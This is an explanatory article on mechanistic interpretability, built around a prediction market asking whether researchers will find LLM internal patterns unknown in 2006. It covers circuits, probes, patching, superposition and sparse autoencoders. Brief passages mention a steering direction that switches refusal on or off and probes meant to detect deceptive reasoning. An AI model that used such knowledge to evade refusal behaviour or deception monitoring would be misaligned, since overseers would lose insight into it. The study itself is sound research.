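# What mechanistic interpretability has found inside transformers that was not known in 2006

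## The 2006 test and what happens inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Most of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. Engineers write an LLM's training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished model runs or decides what any one of those numbers stands for, and researchers have spent years working that out piece by piece. People still disagree about whether they have found anything that would have surprised a specialist in 2006, and one version of that dispute has a deadline.

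That version is a prediction market by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. It runs on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on YES or NO and the price is the crowd's estimate of the probability of YES. Its question is, "By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern" within an LLM "whose semantics would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006?" Yudkowsky decides the answer by his own judgment. He calls 2006 an arbitrary cut-off for the time before the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data.

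Most of the market's description is about what would not count. It starts with an experiment in which researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Yudkowsky objects that the edit revealed nothing unfamiliar. Symbolic AI (also "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI) stored facts as explicit statements, and a GOFAI programmer could have written this fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). He adds that the experiment did not show how GPT-J uses the fact, for instance when it gives directions to the tower from Berlin.

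Spatial coordinates would not count either. If someone found that a text model had learned a map of the world, Yudkowsky would call it a triumph and still answer NO, because video games stored places as coordinates long before 2006. He also rules out the statistical methods of the time: linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of others; principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most; and k-nearest-neighbour search, which classifies a new case by the stored cases most like it. He excludes temporal-difference learning, in which a system uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one, and anything else that neuroscience had described by then.

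His reason is that all of this was available in 2006 and did not get anyone very far. Programs of that kind could not invent a new funny joke, carry on a realistic conversation or do intellectual labour of any sort. LLMs do much more, so he thinks they must contain some cognition beyond the old repertoire. The market is meant to assert that by the end of 2026 nobody will have decoded any of that cognition, and that researchers will have found only the old-fashioned steps a model takes on its way to something more impressive. A January 2025 update summarising one of his comments gives "being able to talk like a person" as an example of what needs explaining. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the point in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies their book on AI risk.

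The market's probability of YES fell from 38% in December 2024 to 34% in January 2025 and 26% in May 2026, when the market was still open. Part of that fall would be expected even if traders' views on interpretability hadn't changed, because less time remained before the deadline. One commenter, presumably Yudkowsky, sold all their NO shares to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest in judging the market. He is the only judge named in the market's description.

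### Is the pattern new, or only the place?

A finding about the inside of a model can be new in three senses, and people who argue about the market often shift from one sense to another. The model may represent or compute something in a way that nobody had thought of in 2006. The pattern may instead be old, in which case the only news is that a network trained on text has come to contain it. Finally, the pattern may explain a capability that AI lacked in 2006.

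An exchange in the market's comments shows how easily a new finding about LLMs can be confused with a new idea about semantics. One trader cited research on how a model that reads about several people and several cities keeps track of who lives where, and called it a step towards YES. Another replied that GOFAI already did this with expressions such as lives(Alice, Paris). Both were right, because the research showed something about LLMs that nobody had known, but the representation it found was an old idea. The rule that follows, given in a further comment, is that the discovered semantics must "teach us something about semantic representations in general" that people did not know in 2006.

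*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the practice of finding old ideas in networks back to well before the transformer. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network could learn to spread a concept over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal components analysis to the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. During the 1990s other researchers took networks that processed sequences and extracted finite-state automata from them, which are simple machines that move from one state to another according to a fixed table. Any comparison between a finding from an LLM and what specialists knew in 2006 therefore has to include this literature as well as symbolic AI.

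A finding can also be new without explaining anything that older machines could not do. Suppose that a model turned out to add two numbers by a method no mathematician had ever used. The method would be new, but it would explain an ability that pocket calculators had in the 1970s. Now suppose that joke-writing turned out to consist of searching a very large number of word associations in a way described in a 1990 textbook. That would explain something the old programs could not do, although nothing in the explanation would have been unfamiliar in 2006. The adding method better fits the question as worded, while the explanation of joke-writing better fits the stated intent. Only a finding that is both unfamiliar and explanatory would satisfy every reading.

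Some traders doubt that anything could pass the 2006 test. At the lowest level, an LLM consists of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step in between, and nobody would call those new. One trader asked whether everything at the next level up might also consist of about a dozen things, all of them known. Then only the organisation of the parts could be new, and even the organising scheme might come from the same dozen. Another trader argued that if researchers came to understand completely how LLMs do what GOFAI could not, and the answer were still NO, the question would be flawed, because the idea of a pattern of cognition unknown in 2006 would probably not be coherent.

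A new arrangement of known parts can count. Someone asked about an LLM that yielded causal models using a modestly different notion of "intervention" from the existing one. The answer was that a different notion, or a more compact representation, "definitely counts", but that knowledge in a familiar format does not, however inscrutably the model acquired it.

That seems right as far as it goes. The methods on Yudkowsky's own list are arrangements of older parts. Nearest-neighbour search needs a measure of distance, a way to sort and a vote, each of which was around long before statisticians put them together in the 1950s, and it was a new idea all the same. So the objection does not make the test impossible to pass. It does show how much depends on the level at which the judge chooses to describe a finding. Another comment quotes an abstract which reports that linear transformers, a simplified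 variety, had learned a "novel" optimisation algorithm that combines momentum with rescaling by the level of noise. Described loosely, that is one more version of gradient descent, the standard way to improve a guess by small downhill steps, and gradient descent is much older than 2006. Described exactly, it may be an algorithm that nobody had written down. (It would have had trouble with the market in any case, which asks about text models.)

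### From text to the next token

An LLM takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It produces whole conversations by doing this repeatedly. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the short example "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which involves most of the machinery. The natural continuation is the rest of the name.

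The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. This text becomes eleven tokens: Mr, D, urs, ley, was, thin, and, bold, a full stop, Mr, D. The token to predict is therefore "urs". The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, typically thousands long in a large model. Both Ds get the same list. The model adds information about their different positions either at this point or inside the attention calculation, depending on the design.

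From then on the model keeps one running list of numbers at each of the eleven positions. Researchers call this the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

A large model has dozens of layers that work this way. No layer erases the stream, but a layer can add numbers that cancel what an earlier one added.

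Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices learned in training to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update the final position, the head compares the query there with the key at each position so far by multiplying them entry by entry and summing the products. A large sum means a good match. The head divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries in the query, which keeps the resulting scores in a manageable range. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

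The weights can be very uneven. If one of the eleven positions scores 6 and the other ten score 0, the first gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 0.98, and each of the others gets about 0.002. The head averages the values from all positions with these weights, so in this example it in effect copies from a single position. It then passes the average through one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at the final position.

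In the Dursley text, the token to copy is the third one, "urs", because it followed "D" last time. A token's starting list contains no information about its neighbours, so a single head working on the starting lists cannot detect that "urs" came after a "D". The task requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token, so at "urs" it adds to the stream a record that the previous token was "D". The head in the later layer, working at the final "D", produces a query that matches such records. It therefore puts its weight on "urs" and writes to the final position whatever raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Rai and colleagues take this pair of heads from a toy model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in 2021. Researchers call the pair an induction circuit, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together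 carry out an identifiable computation.

The MLP part of a layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function replaces every negative number with zero, so a neuron's value is zero unless the stream contains enough of the combination it responds to. When the value is above zero, the neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by that value. At the token "ley", for example, once attention has brought in that "D" and "urs" came before, neurons that respond to the whole name could add what the model has learned about people called Dursley. Barez and colleagues describe the usual roles in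 roughly this way, with attention routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs transforming it and often retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, say "urs", appends it to the text and runs again on twelve tokens to get "ley". A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred such runs. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues point out, and they still work poorly on behaviour that spans many tokens, which is a serious gap in explaining how a model talks like a person.

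Every component only adds to the stream, so the final list is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the attention and MLP layers have added at that position. The score for "urs" therefore splits into contributions from individual components. (The model also rescales the stream at various points, which complicates the split, but for a given text most of that amounts to multiplying by a single number.) This additive structure also lets researchers look at a prediction before it is finished. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist took the stream from the middle of GPT-2 and multiplied it by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The tokens that score highest under this "logit lens" give an idea of what the model would predict at that depth.

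Splitting up the final score misses indirect effects, though. In the Dursley example, the head that recorded "the token before this one was D" wrote its record at the third position, not the last. That head could contribute nothing directly to the final sum, even though the second head depends on that record. To detect such effects, researchers have to interfere with the computation.

Engineers designed all the arithmetic described so far and published the transformer in 2017. The 2006 test concerns what training, rather than any engineer, put into the matrices.

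### Probes, patching and steering

The easiest way to look for something in a model's activations is to train a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field, explains the simplest kind with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher runs the network on many texts about cats and averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, which the researcher hopes represents cats. A new text that produces (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) points almost the same way. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A text that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores only 0.14. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers more often train a classifier on examples labelled as having or lacking a property, then test it on examples it has not seen. According to Barez and colleagues,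 researchers doing this kind of work between 2016 and 2019 found many properties that can be read from activations, including parts of speech, the roles words play in a sentence and sentence length.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, the stream at the last "D" in the Dursley text may well carry a trace of the word "thin" because an attention head moved it there. A probe could find that trace, even though the model would still predict "urs" without it. Much of what a stream contains may be a by-product like this, which no later component reads, or which none reads for the task in question.

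The probe may also have learned to detect something else. If most of the deceptive texts in its training set are fiction and most of the honest ones are not, a probe for deception may detect fiction instead. Astral Codex Ten describes a related problem. A model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, so a probe built from one sort of text would miss the others. A probe that is itself a powerful network can also work out the answer from information that the model never combined. Simple linear probes are popular partly because they are less able to do this.

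Barez and colleagues say that when a probe indicates deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether it is a false alarm. Their definition of a feature reflects this requirement, since a feature must be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it.

Patching is the standard intervention. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, say the Dursley text and the same text about a Mr Denton, whose name the model might split into D, ent and on. The right answer is "urs" for the first text and "ent" for the second. The researcher then runs the Denton text again, but replaces the activation at one chosen place with the one from the Dursley run, and checks whether the answer changes.

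The two-head account can be tested. If it is correct, replacing the stream at the third position in an early layer should switch the answer to "urs", because the second head will copy the wrong name. The same replacement in the last few layers should leave the answer unchanged, because the head has already copied the name to the final position. A probe could not distinguish these cases, because the name is readable at the third position in every layer.

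Researchers usually measure the effect on a scale, such as the score for "urs" minus the score for "ent". If this is +4 on the Dursley text, −4 on the Denton text and +2 after the patch (invented figures again), the patch has covered 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the activation at that place carries about three quarters of the difference. Putting an activation from the Denton run into the Dursley run tests whether the model needs the original activation. If the swap spoils the Dursley answer, it does. If the answer survives, the result is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes make up for a part that a researcher has disabled, which is called the "hydra effect". Patching can also establish that one pathway matters without revealing how many others lead to the same answer.

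Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text. If v is the direction and h the residual stream, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observes the output. The direction often comes from the same kind of averaging as a simple probe, so a probe can find a candidate and steering can test whether it affects behaviour. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. That is much better evidence than a probe alone could give, but Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. Steering can also put the stream into states that ordinary text never produces, in which case the change in behaviour is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

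Each of these methods has a limitation under the 2006 test. A probe needs labelled examples, and somebody must already have the concept to label them. A steering direction made by averaging over chosen texts also requires somebody to have the concept already. Patching can locate something without anyone having a concept for it, but it yields only a location, and Yudkowsky's description explicitly excludes a known location whose contents nobody has decoded. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts that people have no words for, and they call the search for such concepts underexplored.

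## How a network stores more concepts than it has neurons

A linear probe reads a direction in activation space, and steering adds one. Both work for so many concepts that researchers have proposed a general rule, the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept simply corresponds to a direction. When several features are present at once, the activation is a weighted sum:

activation = s₁ × direction 1 + s₂ × direction 2 + …

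Here s₁ is the strength of the first feature in the text. The inner product of the activation with direction 1 (the sum of the products of their matching entries) should give roughly s₁, and adding more of direction 1 should push the model's behaviour towards that concept. The rule covers only how the activation represents a feature. Whether a text is sarcastic may depend on its words in a very complicated way, but the model can still represent the answer along a single direction.

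There is some reason to expect a transformer to represent features as directions. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a later component can pick up a feature in one step if it lies along a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls linear representations the natural format for such a network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a further argument, that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour them. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, one per word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

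Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that directions describe some concepts. Successful probes and steering support the weak version but provide little evidence for the strong one, because researchers mostly report the concepts for which a direction worked.

An experiment with the board game Othello did put the hypothesis at risk. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves. A nonlinear probe could recover the board from its activations, but linear probes failed. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was using the information. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, suggested that the board might still be linear in terms of other features, and Neel Nanda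 found that it was. The model plays both sides, and it represents each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes for those features worked, and so did edits along their directions.

That prediction went against the evidence of the time and turned out to be correct. The episode also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because whenever a linear probe fails, someone can suggest that the researcher looked for the wrong features.

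### A map of the world in Llama-2

Places and dates are a less obvious case for directions than "black" or "mine", because latitude is a quantity and not something a text either has or lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then looked for the matrix W that minimises

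‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activation for one place, Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and λ penalises large weights so that the probe memorises less. This is linear regression with a penalty.

For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of world places that were not in its training data. It explained 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for New York City, where many of the names were obscure. The same method explained 84% of the variance in the death years of historical figures and 89% in the release dates of songs, films and books. A nonlinear probe explained only slightly more for world places (93%), which is fair evidence that the model encodes the information linearly.

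The map might come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model, though. If the model stored only which country each place is in, with one direction per country, a probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to the right spot, so guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but the wrong position, so the model seems to have a geometry of its own that the probe must learn to convert into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

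Researchers also found single neurons that track time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they set one of these neurons to a range of values while the model predicted when a famous song, film and book were written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. The model therefore uses at least one time-related neuron on a handful of prompts, but this is far from enough to show that it uses an internal map to give directions.

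*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found place coordinates in static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers and do no reasoning. The similarity between place names and individual common words correlated with the places' latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of those common words states a coordinate. So a good probe score may reflect little more than which words appear near which place names.

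Yudkowsky excluded this kind of map from his market in advance, citing old video games as the precursor. Gurnee and Tegmark mention an older precursor from neuroscience, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's 1971 report of cells in the rat hippocampus that respond to the animal's location.

### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest Llama-2 model has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which leaves room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, but the model contains information about far more people, places and words than that. If concepts are directions, the proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network uses more directions than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

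Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and added up over the training inputs:

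L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Nothing in this loss rewards superposition as such.

Take five equally important features and two dimensions. A cautious network would give two features a perpendicular direction each and drop the other three. The networks in the experiment instead spread all five around a circle, 72 degrees apart, when the features were sparse enough. Two neighbouring directions of length 1 have an inner product of cos 72° = 0.309, and two that are not neighbours have cos 144° = −0.809. With the biases at zero, the results look like this:

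| Features switched fully on | Scores before the ReLU | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.309, 1.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes both large errors because they are negative, leaving two errors of 0.309 and a total squared error of 0.19. Without the ReLU, the total would be 1.5, which is worse than always outputting zero. This is why a purely linear network never uses superposition. It keeps the most important features, much as principal components analysis would, and drops the rest.

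The third row is the worst failure, because the output points mainly to feature 2, which is off. In the last row, the five directions cancel, so the network cannot distinguish all five features being on from all five being off.

A negative bias can remove the remaining 0.309s. With a bias of −0.447 and somewhat longer directions, the first row comes out exactly right, but the network misses any feature whose value is below 0.309. A smaller bias is a better compromise. For one active feature of random strength, the average squared error is 0.064 with no bias, 0.032 with a bias of −0.447, and 0.016 with a bias of −0.25 and suitably lengthened directions. Storing two features cleanly and losing the other three gives an average squared error of 0.2. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias.

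All of this depends on features rarely being active together. In the pentagon experiment, each feature was active 5% of the time, so exactly one was active in about 20% of inputs and two or more in only 2%. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active in 81% of inputs, and failures like the one in the third row would account for most of the loss.

### The switch from clean storage to sharing

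The change from one regime to the other can be abrupt. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let each be active with probability p = 1 − S, and give the first an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, which is less than 1. The network can ignore the second feature, at an average cost of Ip/3. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. That arrangement makes no error unless both are active, and its average cost (leaving out biases) is p²(1 + I)/6. The two costs are equal when

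p = 2I/(1 + I)

A feature with a tenth of the other's importance therefore gets no storage until p falls to about 0.18, below which sharing gives a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and found a similar boundary. They call it a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the result and solved the bias-free case exactly. His solution is slightly more complicated, because one of the transitions is gradual, and when both features are important and often active, the best network stores them in the same direction, mixing their values. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI also replicated some of the main experiments.

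With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the directions arranged themselves into separate groups with recognisable shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction rescaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 2/5. Trained features clustered at 2/5, at 1/2 (opposite pairs), at 2/3 (triangles) and at a few other values. Features that tended to occur together ended up perpendicular where there was room, while features that rarely did were more likely to interfere. In a separate experiment a network computed the absolute values of its inputs while they were in superposition, so the scheme can do more than store things.

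It is uncertain how much of this applies to LLMs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model. Large models also have far more room, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.016, compared with 0.309 in the pentagon. Superposition would explain why many neurons in LLMs respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues say that superposition in LLMs is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate superposed features, can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. A stronger claim, made in 2026, is that the field has misunderstood superposition altogether.

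If LLMs do store features this way, their weights become harder to read. In the pentagon, the matrix WᵀW connects feature 1 to feature 2 with a strength of 0.309. A reader might conclude that the first concept evokes the second, but the connection is only a side effect of the features sharing the same dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections a central issue for explaining a whole model and not just its response to one prompt.

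### Circles and curves

In the superposition account, each feature still has its own direction. Since about 2024, researchers have found more and more concepts that don't fit that description. In language models, the months of the year and the days of the week each lie on a circle. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Goodfire sells its own methods for working with such structure, but the examples come from many groups.

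A circle of months is consistent with the weak version of the linear hypothesis. If month number k is at the point (cos 30k°, sin 30k°), a linear probe can read each coordinate. But the circle contradicts the idea that a concept has one direction and a strength along it. The midpoint between January and July is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month.

The difference shows up in steering, where researchers change a network's activations to change its output. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car in a valley and found that it represented the car's position along a curve. Moving an activation along that curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump to another part of the hill. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports smooth steering along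 the weekday curve in a language model. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes language models given sequences of arbitrary tokens produced by a random walk on a grid. The activations took on the shape of the grid, and steering in a straight line again caused jumps between its sites.

A model can also save dimensions by representing a quantity along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model counts the characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in time. The model places the counts along a curve that ripples through a few dimensions, which keeps nearby counts distinct. A straight line would need only one dimension, but the points for 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart. Giving every possible count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but take many more dimensions.

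Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to a regularity in text: how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In a twelve-by-twelve table of those frequencies, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Apart from a constant, the principal components of such a table are waves, and the slowest two are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle in twelve months. Plotting the months by those two waves produces a circle. Similar reasoning explains the curve of historical years and the readable coordinates of cities. The circle still appears when every sentence that mentions two months is deleted, because the time of year also affects which other words appear with each month. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine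 Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to reproduce a spherical map of celestial objects previously found in LLMs.

This explanation makes the circles look less promising under the 2006 test. Principal components analysis is on Yudkowsky's list of excluded methods, and someone in 2006 could have used it to produce the circle of months from a large enough table of word counts.

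Curved alternatives to linear representations have so far been applied to only a narrow range of concepts. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear representations are "often an inadequate abstraction", but its experiments cover only numerical settings. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, could apply current curve-fitting methods only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years. Nobody knows how to order animals or kinds of irony along a curve, so linear methods remain the practical choice for most concepts of that sort.

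### How much of this was known by 2006

Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network learned facts about the relatives of 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian. It had only six units to represent each person. After training, some of those units indicated nationality, generation or branch of the family, although Hinton had supplied none of these categories. Such units are very close to modern features. The network had more people than units, but it needed only a few features to tell them apart, so this is not superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that "distributed representation" has long meant both this kind of code and superposition. For example, four shapes in four colours make sixteen objects. Eight neurons can represent them with one neuron for each shape and each colour. Four neurons can also represent them, with a different pattern of on and off for each object. Only the second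 code has fewer neurons than there are shapes and colours to represent.

Paul Smolensky's tensor products of 1990 come closer to the sums of directions in the linear hypothesis. He wanted a network to be able to store a structure such as "Ann thanked Bob" without losing track of who did what. He gave each role and each name its own list of numbers, multiplied every entry of a role by every entry of the name that fills it, and added the resulting tables together. If the lists for the roles are perpendicular, multiplying the total by the list for "thanker" gives back exactly the list for "Ann". If their inner product is 0.1, the result is Ann's list plus a tenth of Bob's. Smolensky analysed this interference and showed that such a memory degrades gradually as more is stored in it. He also addressed how to represent which feature belongs to which object, which the toy models of Elhage and colleagues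 do not address. But he designed his code by hand, whereas their models learned theirs in training.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse coding model to rebuild small patches of nature photographs as sums of patterns from a learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The learned patterns resembled short edges at various angles, like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sparse autoencoders descend from this work. Elhage and colleagues observe that neuroscientists treated neurons as the sparse code for the world, whereas interpretability researchers assume that each neuron helps represent many concepts and look for a sparse code underlying the neurons' activity.

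The mathematics came from compressed sensing, which David Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao developed in papers published in 2006. If only k of the n numbers in a list are nonzero, one can recover the list from roughly k log(n/k) well-chosen weighted sums. For a million features with a hundred active, that is about a thousand sums, up to a constant factor. Compressed sensing uses an elaborate search to recover the list, whereas the toy network has only one matrix and a ReLU, so these results put an upper limit on what superposition can achieve.

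Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Their contribution was to show that a network trained only to rebuild its inputs uses superposition even without a penalty that encourages it, and that the sparsity of the features determines how many the network stores and how it arranges them. The pentagons might well have surprised a specialist in 2006. But the 2006 test is about what a pattern inside an LLM means, and superposition describes how a network packs features together, whatever they mean.

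## Whether the basic units are learned features or neurons

If an LLM stores its features in superposition, single neurons are the wrong place to look for them, and researchers have to find the directions the model uses. From 2023 until about 2025, much of the field tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped persuade the field to give up on neurons said he had been wrong to do so.

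A sparse autoencoder is a second network that receives one activation from the model at a time, such as the residual stream at one token. Call this list of numbers h. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns h into a strength for every item in a dictionary:

f = ReLU(Eh + a)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction per item, each multiplied by its strength:

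h′ = Df + c

The columns of D are the directions, which have length 1, and a and c are biases. The dictionary is usually many times longer than h, but for any one activation nearly all the strengths should be zero. Training adjusts E, D, a and c over a very large number of activations to minimise

L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises the autoencoder for copying inaccurately, and the second penalises the total strength of the directions it uses. Without the second term, the autoencoder could make a perfect copy from directions that have no particular meaning.

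The penalty distorts the strengths that the autoencoder assigns to features. Suppose h contains a single feature of strength s, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. So the autoencoder understates every strength by λ/2 and ignores any feature weaker than that. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI avoided this by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest strengths for each activation and setting the rest to zero. But researchers still have to choose k, just as they have to choose λ and the length of the dictionary.

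After training, a researcher or an LLM reads the texts on which an item is strongest and gives it a label. A second LLM can then use the label to predict the item's strength on other texts. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

A specialist in 2006 would have recognised sparse autoencoders as a form of sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Honglak Lee and colleagues from that year. In 2023, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained these autoencoders on a new target, a one-layer transformer with only 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and learned features out of 14 for how clear and consistent they seemed. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

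In May 2024 Anthropic did the same with the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active at a token. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this item at ten times its highest natural value, the model produced answers on other subjects that mentioned the bridge, and at one point it produced text saying it was the bridge.

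### Where the dictionaries fell short

The same work found that its dictionaries were incomplete. About 65% of the items in the largest one never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million active items. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

The usual measure of quality made such gaps easy to overlook. Researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copies and reported how much worse the model then predicted text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* explains that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, and that a dictionary could miss half or even nine tenths of a model's features while raising the loss by a fraction of a unit. OpenAI used a more informative measure in 2024, when it trained a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4. With the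 copies in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Features also depended on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 items had a single feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 items, that feature had split into three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. The third was a discovery, because nobody had thought to look for it. But if larger dictionaries keep producing finer distinctions, the number of features depends at least as much on the size the researcher chooses as on the model.

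A related failure, absorption, follows from the loss itself. Suppose one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short" have perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 whenever the word is "short". A faithful dictionary uses two items with a total strength of 2. The autoencoder can produce an equally good copy with a lower penalty by giving the "short" item a direction halfway between the two, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), and switching the first item off for this word. The item labelled "starts with S" then works on most words that start with S but fails on "short", and its label gives no hint of the exception. David Chanin and colleagues found this in 2024 when they tested hundreds of autoencoders on identifying the first letters of words. Changing the dictionary's length or sparsity did not eliminate it. Such exceptions would be a serious problem for anyone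 hoping to rely on a feature for deception.

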